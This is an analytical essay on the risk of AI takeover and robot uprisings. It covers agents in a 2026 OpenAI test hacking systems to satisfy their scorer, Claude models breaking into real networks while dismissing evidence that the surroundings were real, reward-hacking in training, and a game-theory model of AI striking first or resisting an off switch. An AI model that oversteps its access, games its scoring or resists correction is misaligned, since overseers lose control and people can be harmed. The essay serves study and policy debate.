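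The evidence about staying switched on points the other way. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs early because doing so would reveal something about the scorer to the others. A creature with an evolved survival instinct would be less willing to do this. The agents' behaviour fits the idea that an AI agent values staying on only as a means, and will give it up when stopping is more useful. But Russell's robot would not have done this either, since it cares only about its own task of fetching coffee. These agents had picked up goals from one another, a possibility that neither side in the 2019 debate had discussed.

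LeCun's remark that self-preservation ends when the coffee arrives also needs a qualification, because a robot could keep acting if it were unsure whether the coffee had arrived. Many of the agents already had the right answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they did not believe the answer would count.

LeCun can take more comfort from the safeguards, which seem to work rather well. OpenAI ran the test without many of the protections in its public products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. When it later tried the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into systems fell more than a hundredfold. Even without those protections, some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But LeCun had asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave safeguards out, and OpenAI had done so on purpose,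 for a reason that sounded sensible.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four similar incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that there was no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had left one open. Each incident involved one agent working alone, or several separate attempts at the same exercise. Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

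It did find recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It also found what it called biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that it was on the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly said that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

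At one point Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address for the next step of its attack. This is a clear chain of instrumental goals, but a modest one. The model sought only enough money for the phone number, and when it could not get it, it found a free email service and did not try to accumulate money.

More resources may make almost any goal easier to reach, but once an AI system has what its task requires, getting more helps very little. A robot that has to deliver one cup of coffee, for example, has no use for a second power station. A takeover would probably be worthwhile only for a system with a goal that it could always pursue further, or one that it could never be sure it had achieved.

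The incidents are also rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as serious. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did similar things about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Training may be giving models a goal that nobody chose. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident and found that, as the run went on, the model cheated more often in elaborate ways, such as searching for hidden files or the code that marked its work. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model readier to try similar tricks in the hacking test. The July agents also reasoned a good deal about how to satisfy their scorer. That does not prove that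 they wanted good marks for their own sake, since an agent that wanted only to pass the test would have had to satisfy the scorer too. But training might make a model care more about its marks than about the people it works for.

A machine that seeks high scores has a reason to take control of whatever does the scoring, even if it has no hostility toward people and no plans for the world. In July, software did the scoring, but a system scored by people would have a reason to take control of those people.

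### Why both sides might fight when a deal would be better

Conflicting goals are not enough to cause a war, since countries have them all the time and mostly don't fight. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that writers on the risk have concentrated on machines that carry out an assigned objective in some disastrous way. He thinks they have neglected the chance that an AGI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, asks when a conflict of that general kind would turn violent, using a theory that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995 to explain wars between states.

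The theory treats war as a lottery between two sides that want shares of the same thing, such as land, money or computing power. The winner takes everything, but both sides lose resources by fighting. A deal avoids those losses, so some division will always leave both sides better off than a war would, provided that they agree about the odds of winning and can trust each other to keep to the deal.

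Suppose that an AI would win a war against humanity with probability 0.3, and that the damage to each side would equal 0.1 of what is at stake. Fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to the AI and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to people. The AI should therefore accept any share above 0.2, and people should accept any share above 0.6, which leaves less than 0.4 for the AI. Any split that gives the AI between 0.2 and 0.4 is better for both sides than fighting.

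Goldstein instead measures the war's damage as the share of the whole that it destroys. If the war destroyed a fifth, the AI would accept any share above 0.24 and people would concede up to 0.44. By either measure, an AI that people allowed nothing would do better by fighting, even though it would probably lose.

Disagreement about who would win can prevent a deal. If the AI puts its chances of winning at 0.6 and people put them at 0.3, the AI will hold out for at least 0.5 and people will offer no more than 0.4. In this example, a deal is impossible whenever the AI's estimate of its chances exceeds people's estimate by more than 0.2, because 0.2 is the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

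| Chance that the AI would win | Least the AI would accept | Most people would concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, and both sides know it | 0.2 | 0.4 | A deal is possible |
| 0.6 in the AI's view, 0.3 in people's | 0.5 | 0.4 | No deal |
| 0.8, and both sides know it | 0.7 | 0.9 | A deal is possible, but a poor one for people |

Goldstein expects such disagreements to be unusually large, because nobody has fought a war like this before and multiple-choice test scores can't be converted into a chance of victory. People may also find it hard to believe that software could beat them, and either side might bluff. The July incident gives this some support, since a company that cannot tell what its own agents are doing may not be a good judge of whether it could defeat them. In late May, someone at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for each other, but the company did not understand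 what was happening until 20 July.

The other main obstacle is that power may shift. In the example, suppose both sides agree that the AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 now but expect it to rise to 0.8. Fighting would then be worth 0.7 to the AI, so it could break the deal and demand at least that much. This would leave people with 0.3 at most, whereas they can expect 0.6 if they fight now. The AI might promise never to ask for more than its present share, and it would be better off making that promise than fighting today. But nobody could enforce the promise once the AI was strong enough to break it.

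Whether people should attack depends on *w*, the fraction of what they value that comes before the shift. The most generous peace possible would give them everything until the shift and 0.3 afterwards, which is worth *w* + 0.3(1 − *w*). This is less than the 0.6 they could expect from attacking whenever *w* is below about 0.43. If the AI is about to become much stronger and most of what people value comes afterwards, it cannot credibly offer them enough today. The AI can work this out too, so it may strike first. War can therefore start even though neither side hates the other and both would have preferred a lasting deal.

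Historians have used the same reasoning to explain real attacks. Goldstein cites Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq could build a weapon. He thinks AI is an especially dangerous case because its abilities may improve in sudden jumps and AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Slow, steady growth is less dangerous, since the two sides can keep adjusting their agreement.

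A compromise between people and an AI would be hard to find because some of the things they would bargain over affect their bargaining power. An AI that agreed to have an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people if they agreed to let the AI improve itself a little.

Even if a war began, both sides might want to limit it. Goldstein models this as a simple game. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With those payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

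Human armies reach that confidence partly through shared and obvious boundaries, such as coastlines and the distinctions between soldiers and civilians and between nuclear and other weapons. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be inside our cities, so people could hardly offer to spare its civilians in return for it sparing ours.

Such a war may still involve some hatred on the human side. Goldstein compares the war to ethnic conflicts that begin when one group fears that another is overtaking it. He also thinks that politicians might use AI as a convenient scapegoat for unemployment and start a war as a distraction.

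### Objections to bargaining with an AI

It isn't obvious who would sign a peace deal for the AI side. The agents in the July incident had no government. They got in each other's way, ignored each other's requests to pause, and in some cases refused to interact with the others at all. Goldstein replies that AI systems might build institutions step by step, and that a war does not require them, since most modern wars are civil wars and a guerrilla movement can be poorly organised. That is true of fighting a war but less so of ending one, because a deal is useful only if whoever makes it can get the others to comply. A swarm of AI agents could therefore be too disorganised to make peace but still able to do a lot of damage.

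The theory also applies only if the two sides are reasonably well matched, as Goldstein accepts. People do not negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. In the example, the room for a deal equalled the two sides' combined losses from war, so it shrinks towards nothing when the stronger side would lose little by fighting and the weaker side has little left to lose. People have no need to make an offer to today's AI systems, which are too weak, and a vastly superior system would have little reason to accept one. Bargaining matters in the period between. Nobody knows how long that period would last, but it could be short if AI improves as suddenly as Goldstein fears.

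Deals between people and an AI are also difficult because people can rewrite the AI. No government can edit what a rival country wants, but LeCun was right that engineers can retrain a machine. As long as retraining works, most owners will see no reason to negotiate with their own software, and they would be in a poor position to start once it stopped working. An AI that expected its owners to retrain it next month would also have little reason to trust any promise they made today. Goldstein focuses on the AI's growing power as the reason promises fail, but people's control over the AI could undermine a deal just as easily.

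It is also unclear what to offer an AI. The theory assumes that both sides want something they can divide, and know how much of it they want. The July agents wanted to pass a test. OpenAI could easily have given them all full marks, but that would have made the test useless. An AI that wanted only full marks might be very easy to satisfy, while one that wanted to use every available machine to improve its score would not be. The two could look alike until there was something worth taking.

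Goldstein assumes that both sides reason well, and calls this a worst case because it shows that even sensible parties might fight. Anthropic's findings suggest that something worse is possible, since a model that explains away inconvenient evidence to continue its task, as people also do, might well overestimate its chances in a war for the same reason.

His remedies include measuring AI systems better, limiting how fast they improve, trading with them and giving them some political rights. He also suggests giving them a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. By his own reasoning this is risky, because although it might help keep a war limited, a state with its own land, income and data centres would also have a better chance of winning.

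## The argument for studying an unlikely uprising

In the incidents of 2026, AI agents sought access that nobody had given them, but this fell far short of a war. Many people who want research on a robot uprising do not claim that one is likely, but think it deserves study partly because nobody knows the odds. Within four years of each other, one group of experts who considered the popular fear of rebellious machines advised reassuring the public, while another told the public that there was cause for concern.

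### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a 25-member panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members included the researchers Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. AAAI asked them, among other things, to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent computers, which it attributed partly to popular films. After months of emails and phone calls, most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The panel's chairs summarised its findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They called this an interim report, but AAAI's page on the panel lists no final one.

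One of the panel's three subgroups, on pace, concerns and control, dealt with the fears. Its members thought the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the more ordinary problems of putting AI to use. They reviewed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design cleverer computers, which design cleverer ones still. The panel was sceptical about this and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling people that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

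Another subgroup took up those challenges and discussed privacy, smoother handovers between machines and people, and machines that could explain their reasoning and goals. AAAI's list of the groups has no such title, but it does include one on "potentially disruptive advances", so the subject may have been toned down. The remaining subgroup considered ethics and law, including who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, for example in choosing a medical treatment or a military target, and how people would respond to machines that display feelings they do not have.

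Despite its scepticism, the panel wanted more research on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex system might do, to minimise surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, and Horvitz and Selman expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. This fits a little awkwardly with the advice on publicity, because a risk that is probably harmless can be worth studying, but researchers would usually wait for the results before telling people not to worry.

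Horvitz and Selman did not explain in any detail why the panel was so comfortable. They came closest when they compared it with an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1975, where biologists discussed the risks of modifying genes. The biologists had an urgent problem, because their field was moving fast and they had recently halted some of their own experiments. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. That was a fair reason to feel relaxed in 2009, but it no longer applies in 2026.

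### The founders' argument from uncertainty

The founders of the Cambridge centre also admitted that they could not measure the risk, but they drew a different conclusion, writing that the difficulty of assessing it was "in itself" a cause for concern, given how much was at stake. Price made the same argument in his own name, saying there was cause for concern unless there were good grounds to be confident that people would come through the arrival of machine intelligence in reasonable shape.

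Uncertainty about a risk is a reason for concern only if there is also some positive reason to take the danger seriously. The risk of an octopus uprising is also difficult to assess, but that difficulty alone does not justify a centre at Cambridge to study it.

Price argued that human intelligence evolved under very tight limits, since a brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on something like 1,000 calories a day. People dominate other species because of what their brains can do. Machines face none of these limits, so they may come to do what brains do, but faster and better, and nobody knows what would happen to people then.

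When people doubted that machines would get that far, he replied that biology produces intelligence with "the glop inside our skulls", which scientists can inspect and, at least in principle, copy. He also challenged them to say where AI would stop. If it could match a fish but not an early mammal, what does the mammal do that no machine could? He refused to argue about what intelligence is, and cared instead about whether machines might control their surroundings better than people do.

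This part of the argument has held up well, since AI has passed most of the limits people predicted for it. But it concerns ability, and is little evidence of whether a capable machine would turn against people. It makes an uprising harder to rule out without making it probable, which is roughly all that Price claimed.

The two groups were closer than their advice to the public suggests, since both wanted research. The panel applied the founders' reasoning to crime. It knew of no case in which criminals or hostile governments had used advances in AI for malicious purposes, but it still recommended work on defences "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Presumably it treated loss of control differently because it thought crime much more likely. If so, the two groups largely agreed on preparing for things that have not happened yet, and disagreed mainly about how likely loss of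 control was.

### The expected saving

The case for study combines four claims. The loss would be vast, the probability is not negligible, study could lower it, and waiting for evidence could be too late. Leaving the last claim aside for a moment, the other three fit into one multiplication:

expected lives saved = lives at stake × probability of the disaster × chance that study yields a remedy × share of the risk that the remedy removes

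Suppose that 8 billion lives are at stake and the probability of losing them all is 0.1%. The expected loss is 8 million lives. If studying the risk has a 1% chance of yielding a remedy, and the remedy would remove a tenth of the risk, the expected saving is a thousandth of 8 million, or 8,000 lives. These numbers are all invented. If the probability is one in a billion instead, the expected saving is 0.008 lives.

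The last column of the table supposes that a government would pay $10 million to save one life.

| Probability that everyone dies | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by study | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 8,000 | $80 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 8 | $80 million |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 0.008 | $80,000 |

The argument would justify funding a research programme larger than any that exists in the top row of the table, but only one researcher for about a year in the bottom row. The number of lives at stake is the same in every row, so the size of the disaster alone cannot settle whether to study it. The argument depends on the probability of the disaster and on the chance that study would work, which is just as hard to know. If that chance were one in a million instead of 1%, the expected saving in the top row would be less than one life.

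### How much would be lost

An obvious objection is that the calculation assumes a robot uprising would kill everyone. Most uprisings in history failed, and a robot uprising that an army put down in a week might kill thousands of people rather than billions. If only one robot uprising in a hundred would kill everyone, then with a 0.1% chance of an uprising, study would save about 80 lives in expectation, plus any it saved in less deadly uprisings.

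Some supporters of the argument count people who have not been born. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) describe the reasoning in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND. Extinction would prevent all future human lives, so even a very small reduction in its probability could have a huge expected value. Nick Bostrom concluded that anyone with an impersonal concern for humankind should treat reducing existential risk as "a dominant consideration".

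The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this sort of reasoning leads to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Others doubt that people can sympathise with trillions of hypothetical strangers, or that they should do so at the expense of family, neighbours and those already in trouble. Defenders reply that favouring one's own time and place is parochial. Willis and colleagues do not take a side.

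People can decide whether to study a robot uprising without settling this dispute. The 8,000 lives in the example are all those of people alive now, so someone who doesn't care what happens in the year 3000 could still accept the argument if they thought the probability was near 0.1%. Counting people not yet born makes a difference mainly when the probability is very small, and in those cases it also creates problems.

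### Whether tiny probabilities can justify anything

Suppose the probability is one in a billion, so the expected saving is 0.008 lives. A supporter can count 8 quadrillion future people instead of 8 billion living ones, which brings the saving back to 8,000. If a critic cuts the probability by a further factor of a million, the supporter can add more future people. The same argument works for the octopuses. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. However little the man believes the stranger, a large enough promise makes the expected gain exceed the loss of the wallet.

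A serious objection to any argument that depends on tiny probabilities is that nobody can tell what those probabilities are. A research centre might prevent an uprising, but it might also accidentally help to cause one, perhaps by publishing a method that somebody misuses. The chance of either could easily be more than one in a billion. Without some way of telling which chance is larger, it is unclear whether the centre would reduce the risk of an uprising or increase it.

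The sensible reply is to give up on the bottom row of the table and argue about the top one. A probability of 0.1% is not tiny by the standards of risks that people already study. By Willis and colleagues' figures, an asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in 10 million years, a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per century, yet astronomers look for such asteroids. A volcanic supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, a chance of about 0.7% per century. If the 0.1% in the example also covered a century, an uprising would be more likely than the asteroid impact and less likely than the supereruption.

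Asteroids leave craters and supereruptions leave ash, so scientists can count them. By contrast, Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and find little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling for assessing it. They also warn that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability. A sceptic therefore can't conclude from a lack of evidence that the probability is one in a billion. That estimate is so confident that someone who made a million predictions with the same confidence should expect to get all of them right.

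This makes the founders' argument from uncertainty more exact. Suppose a person is 99% sure that the probability of an uprising is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 1% chance that this estimate is wrong and the figure is 0.1%. The average, weighted by their confidence in each figure, is about 1 in 100,000. The expected saving is then about 80 lives, 10,000 times what it would be if they were certain of the lower figure. When someone is unsure whether a risk is negligible or moderate, nearly all of the expected loss comes from the possibility that it is moderate, so uncertainty is a reason for concern.

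The argument works only if the higher figure has a real chance of being right. It does not for octopuses, but many specialists think it does for AI. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophe, though most AI catastrophes would not be uprisings.

### Whether study would help

For most of this subject's history, including in 2012, there was no AI agent that could have rebelled, and research on an imaginary machine may tell people very little about the real one. Research could also do harm. If it had a 1% chance of raising the risk by a tenth and a 1% chance of lowering it by a tenth, the expected reduction in risk would be zero.

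Tallinn compared the work to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even if an accident is unlikely and the belt might not help. Price, who reported the comparison, acknowledged that seat belts occasionally make things worse. The comparison makes the case for the research look a little stronger than it is, because crash records show that belts save far more people than they harm, and no similar records exist for research on uprisings.

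A better reply is that some of the research is useful even if no machine ever rebels. The verification work that the AAAI panel wanted would help a hospital trust its software. People also have more influence over this risk than over most others, such as volcanic eruptions. CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), published a few months before the headlines, compares AI to a suspicious package, except that its contents are at least partly up to us.

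Willis and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk, including keeping people in charge of high-stakes decisions, monitoring how systems behave after release, retaining the ability to roll them back, and pausing development until safety protocols exist. Governments and companies could do some of these things without further research. This slightly weakens the case for study, because the obstacle may be a lack of willingness rather than knowledge, and a research centre is better at supplying knowledge.

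### Whether to wait for evidence

Price (2016), in *We need the best of human intelligence to make the best of artificial intelligence*, wrote that people need to get artificial intelligence right "the first time round", because they will not have a second chance. He thought that only "a peculiarly insouciant optimist" would wait and see. Engineers learn from accidents with most technologies, but they could not learn from one that killed them all.

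The objection is that a smaller accident would probably come first. Suppose there is a 90% chance that such an accident would happen early enough for researchers to find the same remedy afterwards. Starting now would then save lives only in the other 10% of cases, and the expected saving would fall from 8,000 lives to 800. Waiting would also let researchers work on real machines instead of guessing what they would be like.

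The July incident at OpenAI is fairly good evidence for this objection. It gave a clear warning, nobody died, and investigators learned more from the agents' records than anyone could have learned from a thought experiment in 2012. But a warning helps only if people understand it in time, and OpenAI took nearly two months to make sense of the first signs. That was quick enough for agents trying to cheat on a test, but it might be too slow if agents were trying to take over a power station.

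If a warning comes too late, there may also be little anyone can do. Willis and colleagues suggest ways to respond to and recover from each of the other disasters in their study, such as stockpiling food for a nuclear war. For AI, they call this "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

By late 2026, the argument for waiting no longer fully applies, because there is some evidence of machines evading control. Anyone who said in 2012 that researchers should wait for such evidence should presumably now support studying it.

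### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The United States has a law that requires the government to estimate such risks. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. The separate bill died in the Senate, as LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) records, but Congress put the Act into a larger law that took effect that December.

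U.S. law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks that could end humanity or set back civilisation worldwide. They must consult officials from across the government, including the Pentagon and the Geological Survey, and report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. The reports must estimate likelihood and consequences separately and list possible threats even if they are very unlikely. The law refers to "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies without naming AI, and that wording is broad enough to include machines released by accident.

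The government must also plan how to look after civilians in a catastrophe, and FEMA must test the plan in an exercise. The planners have to assume that critical infrastructure has failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are in combat or otherwise unable to help much. These assumptions would fit a robot uprising, but they apply equally to a pandemic or a nuclear war. The Act gives the Secretary no power over AI developers. According to the U.S. Code, the only new authority is to coordinate the assessments and reports.

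The first report was due in December 2023. Willis and colleagues carried out the assessment at RAND for the department and FEMA, and RAND announced it in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), a newsletter dated 31 October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. They concluded that global catastrophic risk as a whole was rising, but they could not say with confidence how much the risk from AI was changing. The Act asks for the likelihood of each threat only where an estimate is "reasonably feasible and credible", and they did not think that probabilities should be the main product of their work. The argument for studying an unlikely uprising therefore still lacks the probability estimate it depends on.

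The next report is not due until December 2033. A ten-year cycle is about right for supervolcanoes, but AI has changed greatly in just the two years since RAND's study.

The law is still in place, and PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, a page updated in September 2026, includes the provision on planning for civilians. FEMA, which has to do much of the work, is less secure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), President Trump has suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form, and proposals from members of Congress range from making it a cabinet-level agency to abolishing it.

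### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

A more recent bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would try to measure the risk by testing AI systems. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the text as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does). Developers who refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

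The testers would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control and attempts to deceive the people in charge. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, and it would update its recommendations every year. It would also have to propose ways of managing superintelligence if that seemed likely to arrive, with nationalisation as one possibility. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

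The bill's definition of loss of control is much wider than the usual one. It covers any system that subverts a shutdown mechanism or behaves contrary to its instructions, so a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200 would qualify. Unless the testers separated such cases from the serious ones, the programme would produce a very high figure that was almost useless for judging the risk of an uprising.

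The bill also bars companies only from releasing an untested system, not from running one themselves. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test inside the company. Under the bill, the department could have demanded information about the models beforehand, but the ban on release would not have stopped the test.

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute that takes extinction risk very seriously, called the bill "an exciting step" with a few small problems. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and a year later it had still not had a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leaders of Congress to hold one, citing the recent hacking by AI agents. The Speaker of the House signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before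 the November elections. Trump wrote that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX".

Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that broader negotiations had stalled too. By then Hawley was promoting a different idea, legal liability for AI companies. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said at a hearing on 30 September that he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, and that it was time to make companies pay for the damage their agents do. His uncertainty is a good reason to support his earlier bill, whose purpose is to find out whether the threat is real. Liability is less suited to the largest risks, because no one can sue after a disaster that leaves no courts, though it could make companies more careful about harms such as crashing a hospital's computers.

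Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, does not list their bill among the proposals on the safety of advanced models. It does list the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a bill that would make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down.

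On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Continuous independent testing was among the leading proposals, so the main idea of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill could become law even if the bill does not. Trump would still have to sign any such law, or Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

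## How the probability has been estimated

RAND's assessment for the US government gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, but many others have, with figures from below half a per cent to about even odds. The figures differ partly because people disagree about the risk and partly because they are estimating different events. Some estimates cover human extinction, while others also include humanity permanently losing power but surviving, and the period covered is three years in some and unlimited in others. Almost nobody has estimated the chance of a robot uprising specifically, so deriving that figure means guessing how much of each estimate would involve robots.

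### Carlsmith's multiplication

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith divided the AI takeover scenario into six claims about the period up to 2070. He gave each claim a conditional probability, meaning the probability that it is true if all the earlier claims are true. Multiplying these gives the probability that all six are true. For example, if there is a 0.5 chance of rain and a 0.4 chance that rain would stop a cricket match, the chance that rain stops the match is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

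| Claim | Conditional probability | Chance that this claim and all those above it are true |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at work that brings power | 0.65 | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 0.8 | 52% |
| Difficulty: safe versions are much harder to make than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 0.4 | 21% |
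| Damage: some systems in use seek power against their makers' wishes and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 0.65 | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly everyone has lost power for good | 0.4 | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss ruins humanity's prospects | 0.95 | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Carlsmith based the figure for possibility on his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report, and he invited readers to substitute theirs. His main doubt about incentives was that collections of narrow tools might do most jobs without any system that made its own plans. On difficulty, he worried that developers select systems for good behaviour without directly controlling what the systems are trying to do. But he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that developers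 would watch for systems that only pretended to be safe.

Even if dangerous systems were easier to build than safe ones, Carlsmith did not think they were certain to cause a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to react. He thought disempowerment was less likely still, because people might respond effectively after such a disaster. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the last claim, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. It would be false, for example, if the AI systems that took over went on to create a good future.

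He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. When he tried low and high values for the six claims, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the report's six original factors unchanged.

The figure for possibility looks too low in 2026. Carlsmith counted science and hacking among the kinds of work that bring power, and AI systems now prove theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove and break into companies' networks. Setting possibility to 1 raises the result to about 8%. Companies are also spending heavily to build such systems, and setting incentives to 1 as well gives just under 10%.

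The other factors also depend on when AI arrives, so anyone who updates the first number ought to update them too. If dangerous systems arrive in the 2020s rather than the 2060s, researchers will have had less time to learn how to make safe ones, so the factor for difficulty should probably rise. But people have already seen some of the early accidents that Carlsmith hoped would prompt a response.

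None of the six claims requires robots. Carlsmith mentions armed drones and robots as one possible means of disempowering people, alongside germ weapons, blackmail, political manipulation and hired human helpers. He also points out that an AI system might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services.

If robots mainly carried out a fifth of these catastrophes, a share invented for illustration, the odds of a robot uprising that permanently defeated humanity would be about 1% using Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, and about 1.6% using the updated 8%. Uprisings that people defeated would be more common. The chance of reaching the trillion-dollar stage in Carlsmith's table is about 14%, and a fifth of that is nearly 3%. This still excludes small uprisings, such as the seizure of forty factories, that did less than a trillion dollars of damage.

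### Why a chain can come out too low or too high

Carlsmith discusses several ways in which multiplying the probabilities can mislead. One is that people find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier claims have come true. Suppose two events each have a 50% chance and always happen together. The chance of both is 50%, because the second is certain once the first has happened, but someone who forgets the connection and multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 will get 25%. The claims in the table are also connected. If dangerous AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would suggest that the technical problem was hard and that governments had responded badly, and both would make complete disempowerment more likely.

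The number of steps also affects the estimate. Many people are reluctant to call anything more than 90% likely. If they give 0.9 to each of six claims, the product is 53%, but if they split the same argument into twelve claims and give each 0.9, it is 28%. A sceptic can therefore lower the estimate by dividing the same argument into more steps, even though the argument is no weaker.

A catastrophe could also happen without all six claims being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial reason. Carlsmith therefore called his 5% a lower bound and considered adding a percentage point or two. But it is a lower bound only if his probabilities for the six claims are right, and they could easily be too high.

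Shortening the chain does not solve the problem, because a short chain can leave out conditions that a longer one would make explicit. For "AI systems disempower humanity" to happen, the systems would have to escape notice, survive attempts to shut them down and keep their hardware running. People also tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a bare claim, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument. It seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions were generally wrong. He added that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

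As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three claims, gave them probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.2, and again got about 5%. This is weak support for the estimate because he had deliberately made the two versions consistent.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divided up the argument differently, listing as a separate precondition that some AI systems know they are AI systems and can tell whether they are in training or in use. It looked for evidence for each claim instead of multiplying guesses about them. It found no public example at the time of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes, which left much of the argument speculative. The agents that collected passwords in July 2026 are at least a modest example, but they do not show how stolen passwords could lead to the loss of all human power, and the probabilities for that part of the argument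 remain guesses.

### Surveys of researchers and tournaments of forecasters

One person's judgement may be eccentric, so other studies have asked many people. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so their question covered people living under the rule of AI systems as well as nobody surviving.

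The researchers who were asked about AI advances in general gave a median answer of 5%, while those asked specifically about people being unable to control AI gave a median of 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster and so should not be more likely than the disaster itself. The second question probably got higher answers because mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

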